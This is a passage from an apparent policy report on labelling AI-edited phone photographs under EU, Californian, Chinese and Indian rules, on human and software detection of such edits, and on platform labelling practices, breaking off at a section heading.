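The guidelines give a single list of examples for both exemptions. Many are routine adjustments, such as noise reduction, sharpening, minor cropping, and lightening or darkening. But the list also includes turning a black-and-white picture into a colour one, completing the edges of an image, and "pixel filling for aspect ratio adaptation or enhanced clarity". These operations create content that the original lacked, so they can't be standard editing as the Commission defines it. They can qualify for an exemption only as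 changes that don't substantially alter the picture.

The guidelines require a mark when someone removes, replaces or inserts a person or object in a way that "changes meaning and substance of the content". They also require one for substantial changes to a face, extreme changes in brightness that alter the message, and composites that misrepresent people or events. A group photograph that blends faces from several moments could fall under the rule on composites, even though every face in it is real.

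None of these examples involves a phone camera processing its own pictures. The guidelines exclude mere recordings of the physical world, including those from AI-enabled sensors, but only if AI has not generated or manipulated the data. This exclusion covers what the sensor measures, but not what a neural network adds before the phone saves the file. The Act also doesn't limit the marking duty to changes that the owner requested. The exemption for insubstantial changes refers to input "provided by the deployer", which fits a picture uploaded to an editor better than light falling on a sensor. Taken literally, the exemption wouldn't even cover family photographs, because people using AI privately aren't deployers under the Act. The Commission doesn't read it so narrowly, and a court probably wouldn't either.

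### The three pictures under EU law

The night shot is the easiest to classify. If the phone only merged frames by conventional calculation, the result doesn't count as AI output. If a neural network reduced the noise and brightened the scene, the Commission's examples exempt that too. But suppose a driver hits a pedestrian on an unlit crossing, and a witness's phone makes the crossing look well lit. The exception for extreme brightening might then apply, because the photograph would wrongly suggest that the driver could easily have seen the pedestrian.

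The guidelines don't clearly settle whether the zoom shot is exempt. They exempt sharpening and pixel filling for clarity, but Google describes its zoom as adding new pixels, which is hard to call standard editing. The answer therefore depends on whether the added detail substantially changes the picture. Slightly crisper brickwork probably doesn't, but a different letter on a number plate may. The phone can't detect such an error because it has no correct letter to compare with the generated one. A cautious maker will therefore mark every picture that goes through the model, as Google does.

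A photograph with a person removed needs a mark if the removal changes its meaning. Erasing a minister from a picture of a meeting plainly changes the meaning, but erasing a stranger from a beach photo is a harder case. The Commission's guidance on deepfakes gives removing a passer-by as an example of a background edit that may matter little to whether a picture seems authentic. But that guidance interprets the user's duty and doesn't settle whether the maker must add a hidden mark.

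A professional user also has to consider the context, because the same edit could create different duties for a newspaper and a furniture shop. The Commission warns that substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic pictures may affect how authentic they seem. It is more relaxed about backgrounds in advertisements, provided that they don't mislead people about the product.

Apple's practice doesn't fit this test well. According to WinFuture, Extend always adds a watermark, even though widening a landscape to fit a frame resembles the pixel filling that the Commission exempts. Small Clean Up retouches get no watermark, even if they change the picture's meaning. Apple might argue that the Act requires only what is technically feasible, and that a watermark can't reliably record such a small change. But that wouldn't obviously excuse leaving out metadata, which doesn't depend on how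 many pixels changed.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the timetable shortly before Article 50 took effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 24 July as the publication date of the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force three days later.

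The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Newer systems had to comply from the start, and professional users had to disclose deepfakes from 2 August regardless of the system's age. The better-known delays to December 2027 and August 2028 apply to high-risk AI systems and don't postpone the rules for photographs.

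All the deadlines for photographs have now passed, but unmarked pictures from the earlier period remain lawful. The Commission doesn't expect anyone to add marks to pictures made before 2 August. An older editing tool could also lawfully produce unmarked pictures during the transition, so a missing mark on a photograph from October 2026 proves very little, even if the tool's maker followed the law.

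It is also unclear whether the grace period covers tools added through software updates. Clean Up was on the market well before August, but Apple released Extend and Spatial Reframing in September and began adding SynthID in late October. If Apple offered the new tools in the EU, the grace period would cover them only if they counted as part of an older system, and the Omnibus doesn't explain how to decide that for generative tools.

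### The voluntary code

The EU also has a code of practice for companies that want an agreed way to comply. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the Commission published it on 10 June after consulting on two drafts. It calls for providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, so that a picture may keep one mark if it loses the other.

Another measure, which is optional, encourages companies to include more information about a file's origin in the signed metadata. IPTC (2026), which promotes such standards, interprets this as a reference to C2PA. The code also expects providers' terms and conditions to forbid users from intentionally stripping metadata. This might deter businesses that could lose their accounts, but it is unlikely to stop forgers.

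The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* covers how to mark a picture, while the guidelines cover which pictures need a mark, so a phone maker can't use the code to settle whether its zoom falls under the Act. According to the code, signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show authorities that their own methods are adequate. Under the Omnibus, codes of this kind don't create a legal presumption that a signatory complies.

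Google signed the code on 24 July, as Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories also included Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but in September it did not include Apple or Samsung. Their absence doesn't show that they break the Act.

### California's rules for AI companies, platforms and cameras

California adopted its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in September 2024. AB 853, an amendment signed in October 2025, delayed the law's effective date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. It also extended the law to large platforms and to makers of cameras and phones.

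| Who has the duty | What they must do | Start date set by AB 853 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users | Add a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and supply a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| Large platforms, including social networks and search engines, with more than two million monthly users | Look for standard provenance data, show users what it indicates and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
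| Makers of capture devices, including phones | Add a hidden disclosure by default and give the user a choice about including it | 1 January 2028, for devices first produced for sale in the state from that date |

SB 942 has no exemption for standard editing, so its coverage of an edit depends largely on whether the software is a generative AI system. The law defines this as a system that can produce synthetic content emulating the structure and characteristics of its training data. A diffusion model easily fits that definition, but a network that only removes noise is harder to classify because it also learns what photographs usually look like.

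The law is also unclear about whether edited photographs must carry a hidden disclosure. Providers must offer a visible disclosure for content that their system "created or altered", but the hidden disclosure is required for AI-generated content that the system "created". This wording could exclude edited photographs. However, the hidden disclosure must name the system that created or altered the content, which suggests that legislators meant to include edits. Providers face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so they have good reason to mark edited photographs until a court decides.

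SB 942 therefore requires nothing for the night shot if the phone used only conventional processing, but this is less clear if it used a trained network. The zoom shot and the erased person both involve a generative model, but it is unclear whether the model "created" the resulting picture. Under SB 942, unlike the EU's rules, it doesn't matter whether the change affected the picture's meaning.

The rule for capture devices will cover all three pictures when the phone first takes them, but it requires very little information. The hidden disclosure must include the maker's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. It need not mention noise reduction or generative zoom, so a phone could comply without disclosing anything about how it processed the picture. The requirement is close to Google's idea of a record for every photograph, but it leaves out how the phone made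 the picture.

Future Pixels may still need changes to comply with AB 853. Bray found that the record identifies a Pixel 10 only as "Pixel camera", which may not be specific enough. Google also gives owners no way to turn credentials off, whereas the law requires makers to give users an option. Because the law lets owners decline the disclosure, a missing record will prove little even after 2028.

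From January 2027, AB 853 will require platforms to tell users when reliable provenance data shows that a generative system made or "substantially altered" a picture, or that a capture device recorded it. The zoom shot could fit both descriptions. The law doesn't define a substantial alteration, so the question of what counts as one, which SB 942 mostly avoids for editing tools, comes up when someone posts the picture.

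### China's visible and hidden labels

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September that year, together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025.

A hidden label in the file's metadata identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. The visible label must be easy to notice, and under the standard its lettering on an image must be at least 5 per cent as high as the picture's shorter side is long. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels therefore needs lettering at least 150 pixels high. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record of the request for at least six months.

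China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", its term for techniques that generate or edit media with deep learning and similar methods, determine which services need visible labels. These include services that might mislead the public, such as face swapping, and others that can generate or significantly change content. The rules also cover image enhancement and restoration, and require an unobtrusive mark on anything a user generates or edits with a deep synthesis service. They contain no equivalent of the EU's exemption for standard editing.

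On this reading, an online tool that uses AI to brighten a dark photograph would have to add at least a hidden label, however slight the change. But the rules govern internet information services, and it is unclear from the texts whether these include a camera that processes its pictures entirely on the phone, so both the night shot and the zoom shot are in doubt. The rules apply much more clearly to an online service that erases people. It needs the hidden label, and probably the visible one too, because removing someone can significantly change what a picture shows.

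The measures also require users to declare AI-generated content when they publish it. Platforms must check the metadata and add a notice describing the content as generated, possibly generated or suspected of being generated, depending on the evidence. In the EU, Article 50 imposes few such duties on private users or platforms.

### India's exemption for good-faith editing

India's February 2026 amendment to its rules for online intermediaries requires labels on synthetic media that look real. It exempts routine or good-faith editing, including enhancement, colour adjustment and noise reduction, if the editing doesn't materially alter or misrepresent the content's substance, context or meaning.

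The night shot would normally be exempt. Whether the zoom shot is exempt again depends on whether the model changed something important. Removing a passer-by could qualify as good-faith editing, but removing a witness from a picture of a fight would not. The reference to good faith may help an owner who didn't know that the camera had invented a letter, but it doesn't help anyone who later relies on that letter. The rules bind online intermediaries, so it is doubtful that they cover processing inside a phone's camera.

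### The three pictures compared

| Rule | Brightened night shot | Diffusion-enhanced zoom | Person removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: maker's hidden mark | Exempt unless the brightening changes the meaning | Undecided; depends on what the model changed | Required if the removal changes the meaning; unclear for a passer-by |
| EU: user's visible disclosure | Not for private use; rarely for professional use | Only for professional use, if the result is a deepfake | Only for professional use, if the result is a deepfake |
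| California: AI provider's hidden disclosure | Not for conventional processing; unclear for a trained network | Probably required, but "created" leaves doubt | Probably required, but "created" leaves doubt |
| California: camera's hidden disclosure, for new devices from 2028 | Maker, device and time, but not the processing | Maker, device and time, but not the generated detail | Covers the original capture, not the later edit |
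| China: provider's labels | Unclear if the processing stays on the phone | Unclear if the processing stays on the phone | Hidden label for an online tool, and probably a visible one |
| India: label on synthetic media | Normally exempt | Exempt unless it materially misrepresents the scene | Depends on what the removal changes |

The zoom shot has no certain answer in any of these places.

### How broad should the exemption be?

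Supporters of a broad exemption worry that too many labels will make them all useless. Meta warned against a growing collection of labels "overwhelming people" when it signed the EU code, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). This objection applies mainly to visible labels.

Hidden marks can still become less useful if makers put them on every photograph that a neural network has sharpened, because finding a mark on a suspicious picture would then reveal little. An editor or a court could also mistake an honest photographer's harmless correction for evidence of fakery. And a narrow exemption would single out AI for changes that people can make by hand. Someone who paints over a passer-by with conventional software has no duty under Article 50, even if the result looks identical to an AI edit.

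Supporters of a narrow exemption can reply that nobody knows at the time of an edit what the picture will later be used to prove. A stranger erased from a beach photograph may turn out to be a missing person. A maker can easily record that its generative tool ran, but it can't foresee how the picture will be used. An exemption based on meaning requires the maker to make that judgement, and gives it a commercial reason to decide that its own processing is harmless.

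The case for a narrow exemption is stronger for automatic changes, because if the law excuses the camera maker, there may be nobody else who knows about the changes and can disclose them.

These arguments support a narrow exemption for hidden records and a broad one for visible labels. The EU's two duties already allow for that difference, but the Commission's examples also exempt quite a lot from the hidden mark. C2PA's standard already lets makers record which part of a picture changed. Doing so could remove much of the objection to a narrow rule, because a harmless correction would not cast suspicion on the whole photograph.

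## Whether viewers can detect AI alterations

Disclosure would matter less if people could spot altered photographs themselves. Researchers have tested this ability with three tasks: deciding whether a photograph has been altered, locating the alteration, and telling a real photograph from an image generated entirely by AI.

Most of the widely quoted detection rates are for wholly generated pictures. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) showed 104 people a mixture of real and generated landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants recognised 63.7 per cent of the generated pictures overall, but only 29 per cent of those from a model called FLUX.1-dev. Such rates are a poor guide to how well people detect phone edits, because any part of a generated scene may contain a telltale mistake, whereas a photograph with one passer-by removed is still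 almost entirely what the camera recorded.

### Edits made by hand

The best-known experiments on altered photographs are older than the phone editing tools. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, showed 707 people ten photographs each, half of them altered. The changes, which one of the researchers made by hand in an editing program, included whitening teeth, removing wrinkles, adding or removing objects, bending buildings and putting shadows on the wrong side.

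People flagged 60 per cent of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of the originals. Someone guessing at random would flag both at about the same rate, so the gap shows that people had some ability to detect the alterations.

Participants who flagged a picture as altered then saw it again with a grid of nine boxes over it and chose the box where they thought the change was. They located 45 per cent of the alterations, compared with 24 per cent for random clicking. The scoring was lenient because clicks on nearby evidence of the change also counted.

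For a second experiment, with 659 people, the researchers took their own photographs to be sure nobody had edited the originals. They also asked everyone to point to a likely alteration, even in pictures that seemed genuine. This time people flagged 65 per cent of the altered pictures but also 42 per cent of the originals, perhaps because always having to look for an alteration made them more suspicious. They located 56 per cent of the changes, compared with about 23 per cent expected from guessing, an estimate based on where people clicked on the unaltered versions.

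When people were shown an altered picture, 18 per cent of the time they correctly said it was altered but pointed to the wrong place. In a dispute over a photograph, such a viewer would rightly distrust the picture but might reject a genuine detail and accept the false one.

In the experiment, people caught edits more often when the colour and brightness of the pixels changed more, averaged over the whole picture (a correlation of 0.80). This suggests that small edits are harder to notice.

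### Objects removed by AI

*Human Detection of Machine-Manipulated Media* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) tested a kind of edit closer to Magic Eraser or Clean Up. The researchers' software found an object in a photograph, removed it and filled the gap with a plausible background. Visitors to a public website saw one of these altered pictures beside an unaltered photograph of something else, and were asked to choose the one with something missing. The site then revealed the answer.

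Among people who judged at least ten pairs, accuracy rose from 78 per cent on the first pair to 88 per cent on the tenth. For edits an outside rater considered high quality, it rose from 75 to 83 per cent.

These scores are much higher than those of Nightingale and colleagues, but choosing between two pictures is easier than judging one alone. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, 78 per cent on pairs is equivalent to about 71 per cent on single pictures. People may also have partly learned to tell two collections apart, because the altered pictures came from visitors' uploads and the unaltered ones from a research collection. The researchers suggest that people may have been learning which scenes allow a convincing removal.

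The improvement is still encouraging, since it took little more than a minute of practice. But it depended on immediate feedback, which people don't get when they look at photographs in a message or a news feed.

### More convincing edits

The removal software on that website dates from 2018. In *A Large-scale AI-generated Image Inpainting Benchmark*, Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025) used newer models, most based on Stable Diffusion, and measured how much the quality of an edit affects whether people detect it. They showed 42 people 1,000 pictures in batches of 20. Half were unaltered, and inpainting models had changed part of each of the others.

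The researchers had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to sort the edits by how convincing they were. The model first classified each edited picture as realistic or not. It then compared the realistic ones with their originals, once in each order. An edit counted as deceiving if the model chose it over the original in either comparison, or classified both pictures as real in both.

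People detected 74 per cent of the least convincing edits, 60 per cent of an intermediate group that looked realistic alone but failed the comparison, and 35 per cent of the deceiving ones.

Each group contained only altered pictures, so a score of 35 per cent means that people called 35 per cent of the pictures in that group altered. It does not mean that they were worse at telling altered pictures from real ones than someone tossing a coin. Someone who trusted every picture would score zero on all three groups and 100 per cent on the unaltered photographs. People in this study called about two thirds of the deceiving edits real, but still got 67 per cent of all the pictures right.

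If every picture counted equally towards that overall score, people must have flagged at most about a fifth of the genuine photographs. So they were more likely to flag a deceiving edit than a genuine photograph, though they missed most of the edits.

People were worse at finding the change. They drew a box around the part they suspected, and the researchers scored it by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A box of the right size, shifted sideways by half its width, would score 0.33. The average score was 0.40 for the least convincing edits and 0.13 for the deceiving ones.

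### Clues outside the edited area

Many inpainting models leave clues outside the edited area because they compress the whole photograph, edit the compressed version and then redraw everything, which slightly alters the rest of the scene. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, removed those clues by restoring the original pixels everywhere outside the edit.

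They then tested 153 people, who judged 20 pictures each, one at a time. People flagged 63.8 per cent of the ordinary edits and 56.2 per cent of those with the original pixels restored. They flagged only 28.4 per cent of real photographs, so they were about twice as likely to flag a restored edit as a real picture. The researchers describe the 56.2 per cent figure as close to guessing because it is only 6.2 points above 50, but that is too pessimistic given how much less often people flagged real photographs.

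The drop shows that people had been using clues outside the edit, especially in faces. In portraits edited somewhere other than the face, restoring the original pixels outside the edit cut detection from 70.6 to 55.1 per cent. Restoring them in indoor scenes without faces made almost no difference. Apple's editing tools are meant to leave the main subject's face alone, so viewers may lose their best clue.

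### Current editors

Results from other recent work depend heavily on the editing tool. In *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (2026), raters judged, by majority vote, that about 79 to 84 per cent of inpainted pictures were manipulated. But those pictures came from older models such as GLIDE, and a majority vote hides individual raters' mistakes.

*CannyEdit* (2025) reports a test in which 137 people saw an edited picture beside a real one and had to identify the edit. General users were right 49.2 per cent of the time and people with experience of AI images 42 per cent, when guessing would give 50. They identified the results of competing editors 76 to 89 per cent of the time. The researchers were testing their own editor and showed only its successful edits, so this is close to a best case for the technology. Still, it shows that people may do no better than chance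 at spotting a good edit.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) includes pictures of everyday objects with an essential part removed, 64 per cent of them edited with Google's Nano Banana 2 and the rest with a manual eraser. Three people rated the visible signs of editing from 1 to 5, without knowing which pictures had been edited. The average was 2.8 for the edits and 1.4 for the originals. Attentive people could therefore see traces of many removals, but these averages don't show how many edits would have fooled them, or which tool left the traces.

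None of these experiments used the editing tools built into Samsung, Google or Apple phones, so it is unclear how often people would notice edits made with Clean Up or Magic Eraser.

### Looking at an edit and missing it

A viewer can look straight at an edit and still accept it. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) used webcams to track where 59 people looked while they judged whether AI had modified a photograph. The edits were small or large, and plausible or absurd. In one picture, the small edits replaced a dog with a cat or a toaster, and the large ones replaced a bed with an ottoman or a surfboard.

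People spent about 60 per cent of their viewing time on the large edits and 16 per cent on the small ones. An absurd replacement roughly doubled the odds that they recognised an edit, while the size of the edit had a much weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

Deng's analysis covers 1,704 views of altered pictures. People looked at the edited area in 1,381 of these views, but they correctly called the picture altered in only 841 of the 1,704. So in at least 540 views, someone looked at the edit and did not call the picture altered.

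The study was small, webcams track gaze imprecisely, and the analysis doesn't account for some pictures being harder than others. The result is still plausible, and it is discouraging for anyone trying to spot phone edits. Removal tools are designed to fill a gap with something that fits the scene, so viewers will rarely see anything out of place where an object was removed.

Deng suggests that platforms could spare viewers some warnings by not labelling edits that attract little attention. This exemption would probably cover the erased wedding ring. But viewers may need labels most on these edits, because they can't protect themselves against an edit they don't notice.

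### What a viewer's suspicion is worth

Most of these experiments used a far higher proportion of altered pictures than people are likely to find in a family album, which affects how much to trust a viewer who says that a picture looks fake.

Suppose that 10 per cent of pictures are altered, and that a viewer flags 60 per cent of the altered ones and 40 per cent of the unaltered ones. Out of 1,000 pictures, the viewer flags 60 of the 100 altered ones and 360 of the 900 unaltered ones. Only 60 of the 420 flagged pictures, or about 14 per cent, are altered.

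The viewer's approval is also weak evidence. Of the 580 pictures the viewer accepts, 40 are altered, or about 7 per cent. The chance that a picture is altered therefore rises from 10 per cent to 14 if the viewer rejects it and falls to 7 if the viewer accepts it.

If a proportion *p* of pictures are altered, and a viewer flags a proportion *h* of the altered pictures and a proportion *f* of the unaltered ones, then the proportion of flagged pictures that are altered is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies this formula to the rates at which people flagged pictures in experiments, again assuming that 10 per cent of pictures are altered.

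| Experiment | Altered pictures flagged | Unaltered pictures flagged | Flagged pictures that would be altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues, first experiment | 60% | 28% | 19% |
| Nightingale and colleagues, second experiment | 65% | 42% | 15% |
| Nebioglu and colleagues, ordinary inpainting | 63.8% | 28.4% | 20% |
| Nebioglu and colleagues, original pixels restored | 56.2% | 28.4% | 18% |

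Catching more edits would help the viewer in the example less than raising fewer false alarms. If the viewer caught every edit but still flagged 40 per cent of unaltered pictures, only 22 per cent of the flagged pictures would be altered. If the viewer instead halved the false alarms without catching any more edits, the figure would be 25 per cent. Advice that simply makes people more suspicious could make matters worse by leading them to reject more genuine photographs.

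### Whether software does better

Software can detect AI alterations better than people can under favourable conditions. Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran four existing detection programs on the same 1,000 pictures, and the programs scored between 50 and 62 per cent overall, below the human score of 67 per cent. A program called TruFor scored 95 per cent and caught 99 per cent of the deceiving edits after it was retrained on the researchers' own collection of edits.

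Detection programs also raise false alarms. CAT-Net, another retrained program, caught every altered picture but scored only 69 per cent overall, so it must have flagged about six in ten genuine photographs. TruFor's scores imply that it flagged about one in ten. If only 10 per cent of pictures were altered, nearly half of those TruFor flagged would still be genuine. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) checks for over-flagging like CAT-Net's by testing whether a detector that flags an edit also accepts the original photograph.

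The programs were also retrained on edits from the same inpainting models that produced the test pictures. In *Seeing the Edit* (2026), detectors trained on edits from Google's Nano Banana learned to recognise a trace that this editor leaves across the whole picture, and they lost most of their accuracy on edits made with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. A detector may therefore need retraining whenever a phone maker changes its editing model, and people outside the company may not know when that happens.

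#### When the original pixels return

Nebioglu and colleagues show why a detector's good results can be misleading. The commercial detector Hive Moderation was right 91 per cent of the time on a mix of real pictures and ordinary inpainted ones. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the edit, leaving the generated content unchanged, its accuracy fell to 55 per cent. The accuracy of Sightengine, another commercial service, fell from 93 to 56 per cent.

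Hive's 55 per cent is an average of two very different results. It caught only about 10 per cent of the restored edits, but its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of real photographs. If it checked 1,000 pictures, 100 of them altered in this way, it would flag about ten altered pictures and five genuine ones. A flag would therefore deserve attention, but a pass would be almost no evidence that a picture was unaltered, because about 90 of the altered pictures would also pass.

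To find the cause, the researchers ran real photographs through the model's compression and redrawing steps without editing them. The research detector Corvi2023 flagged 91 per cent of these as fake, compared with 1 per cent of untouched photographs. It flagged 89 per cent of ordinary edits but only 11 per cent of restored edits. The detector had learned to recognise the redrawing that usually accompanies an edit, and could barely detect the edit itself.

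Exploiting this weakness takes no special skill, because Photoshop's Generative Fill and other common tools can already keep the original pixels outside the edited area. The detector Corvi2023 was 58 per cent accurate on Photoshop's results. Retraining helped only partly. The best detector trained on edits with the original pixels restored reached 75 per cent, and detectors did worse on edits from models they hadn't been trained on.

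#### Small edits

Small edits are difficult for automated detectors to find. In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested detectors trained to recognise wholly generated images on more than 300,000 inpainted ones. The detectors did little better than chance when the edit covered less than 5 per cent of the picture, and improved substantially when it covered more than 20 per cent.

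Five per cent of a 12-megapixel photograph is 600,000 pixels, equal to a square about 775 pixels wide. Many faces in group photographs and almost all number plates and rings are smaller than that.

The detectors also failed on edits made with Adobe Firefly and the Flux models, which Pandolfini and colleagues attribute partly to the realistic textures these models produce. They may be right, but their data can't separate the effect of texture from that of edit size, because the Firefly and Flux edits covered 5.5 per cent of the picture on average, while those from the four models the detectors handled best covered 56 per cent.

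At least one detector can find some small edits. B-Free, designed to avoid misleading shortcuts, caught 51 per cent of restored edits that covered less than 5 per cent of the picture, and 99 per cent of those that covered more than 40 per cent. Its result on the small edits was far better than guessing, because it wrongly flagged only 2 or 3 per cent of real photographs. Nebioglu and colleagues nonetheless call the 51 per cent figure chance level.

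General-purpose AI models cannot replace a specialised detector. According to *MissingBench-Verified*, models that can interpret images often report that a removed part is still there. Viewers, detectors and chatbots could therefore all miss a small Clean Up retouch, which Apple reportedly leaves without a watermark.

### Detail that the camera added

All of these experiments concern deliberate edits. None tested whether viewers notice detail generated by a phone's zoom, faces smoothed by the camera or group shots merged from several moments, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested this.

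The closest evidence on whether people notice face smoothing comes from Nightingale and colleagues, who showed people retouched faces. In their second experiment, people seldom both recognized that a picture had been retouched and found the retouching. This is unsurprising, because a stranger can't know that a face used to have a wrinkle. But the researchers retouched the faces by hand, and an automatic filter might be easier or harder to notice.

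For software, the closest evidence is that the detector Corvi2023 flagged 91 per cent of real photographs after a model had merely redrawn them. If a phone's generative zoom leaves similar traces, a detector might flag a photograph as fake even though its owner hadn't edited it. Nebioglu and colleagues didn't test phone cameras, so this is only a possibility, but it is a good reason not to treat a detector's result as proof that the owner edited a picture.

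A test of whether viewers can detect automatic processing would have to ask them about facts, such as which letters are on a sign or whether two people were smiling at the same moment. Asking whether a picture was altered wouldn't work, because every phone photograph is processed. The researchers would need to know the right answers, which they could get from a closer photograph of the sign or from the separate frames of the burst.

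They would also need two versions of each picture, made from the same shot with and without the processing being tested, and each viewer should see only one. The unenhanced copies that Pixel phones save with their long-range zoom pictures would work. Viewers should be free to answer that they can't tell. A blurred letter should often get that answer, while a crisp but invented one may get a confident mistake. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much the processing misleads people.

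The researchers should choose the scenes before seeing what the phone does to them, so that the results show how common mistakes are. Testing those who took the photographs separately from strangers would also be worthwhile, because they saw the scene and might notice an invented detail that nobody else could.

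## What happens to the disclosure when a photograph is shared

People and software both miss many AI edits, so viewers often depend on whatever disclosure the phone attached. That disclosure helps them only if it is still there when the picture arrives and their app shows it.

For example, a Pixel 10 owner might photograph a friend on a beach, then turn a litter bin into a sandcastle with Reimagine, a Google tool that changes part of a picture in response to a typed request. The file leaves the phone with signed Content Credentials, IPTC metadata for generative editing and a SynthID watermark. It has no visible label, whereas a Samsung phone would have put one on the picture.

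### In a message

If the owner sends the picture through Google Messages and the credentials arrive intact, the friend can open its details and see that it came from a camera and was edited with AI tools. Sood reports that this works only in the Android app, not in the web version.

Before the release, PhoneArena reported that Google was preparing roughly 18 descriptions, including one for pictures that AI may have partly made. Sood's account of the finished feature mentions only a few, close to the four lines in Google Photos, so Google may not be using the longer list.

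If an earlier app has removed the credentials, the "How this was made" section doesn't appear, even though the SynthID mark may still be in the pixels. The friend could check for the mark by uploading the picture to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini checks for both SynthID and Content Credentials, but only for signed-in users.

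### What makes a platform add a label

A social network may label a picture because it found metadata in the file, because its own detector classified the picture as AI-made, or because the uploader declared that it was. Metadata is precise but easily lost. Detectors can work without it but make mistakes, and declarations depend on the honesty of the person posting.

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms whose policies mention metadata or similar signals, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Fortune reported in May 2024 that TikTok would start labelling uploads that carried other companies' Content Credentials. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that LinkedIn displays the credentials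 themselves when a file has them.

YouTube also reads credentials, but on its help page it promises a label only when they show that AI made the entire video. It may also relay other disclosures. If the beach picture appeared in a slideshow, YouTube might not label it, because its credentials record only a partial edit.

Pinterest combines metadata with classifiers that look for AI content without "obvious markers", according to its help page. YouTube added a detector in May 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that creators can change a label they think is wrong, unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the metadata shows that the video is fully AI-generated. These exceptions seem sensible, because both rely on records that are more reliable than the detector's guess.

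X labels some posts automatically but doesn't explain how it detects AI. In November, its head of brand safety presented new labels that would describe how someone had used AI in a post (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). X hopes creators will correct the system's mistakes and so help train it.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of four platforms in August. The table updates that comparison to include Meta's December rule, described below.

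| Platform | Metadata it looks for | Its own detector | Uploader's declaration | Where the label appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | C2PA and IPTC | Not described | Required for realistic images, video and audio | On the post or in its description or menu |
| TikTok | C2PA | Not described | Required for realistic scenes or people that AI generated or significantly edited | On the post |
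| YouTube | C2PA | Yes | Required if AI generated or meaningfully altered realistic content | On the video or in its description |
| X | Not described | Automatic labels, method not described | Optional | On the post |

Labelling still depends heavily on creators' own declarations. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected a sample of Instagram and TikTok posts in which creators had added about 40 per cent of the AI labels.

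### Meta's label since 2024

Meta's labelling policy grew out of a dispute over a video that AI had not altered. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed with Meta that the clip broke no rule, because the relevant rule covered only AI-altered media. The Board also recommended that Meta label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing them, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*.

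The "Made with AI" label followed in May 2024. Instagram required people to declare AI use in realistic video and audio, but not in images. It labelled images only if its systems detected AI, so whether a photograph got the label depended almost entirely on its metadata.

Photographers soon found Meta's "Made with AI" label on pictures they had taken themselves. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests by PetaPixel in which Photoshop's generative fill triggered the label even when the edit covered only a "tiny speck". Meta explained that retouching tools were adding the same industry-standard signals it used to find AI images. The metadata correctly recorded that a generative tool had edited the picture, but the label misdescribed the photograph.

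In July 2024 Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info". The new label was no longer false for retouched photographs, but it was less informative, because it could mean either that AI had made the whole picture or that it had only removed a speck.

Meta changed the labels a second time in September, to "better reflect the extent of AI used in content", as the company put it in a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). Data Phoenix reported that Meta kept the label visible on wholly generated pictures but moved it to a menu on edited posts.

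Meta's help page still described that arrangement in April 2026. If the metadata shows that AI created a picture, Meta puts "AI info" on the post. If it shows that AI only modified the picture, viewers have to open the post's menu to find out. Even changing a picture's size or colours with an AI tool can leave a signal, the page says. On Instagram, the beach picture would therefore have looked like any other post unless someone opened the menu.

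Few people are likely to open a menu to find the notice. Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted more than a trillion views of the "AI info" label on Instagram and just over 60 million occasions when someone tapped it or took some other action, or about one action for every 17,000 views. On Facebook it was about one for every 15,000. Many people may have understood the label without tapping it, but they can't see a notice hidden in a menu unless they open the menu.

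#### The December 2026 rule

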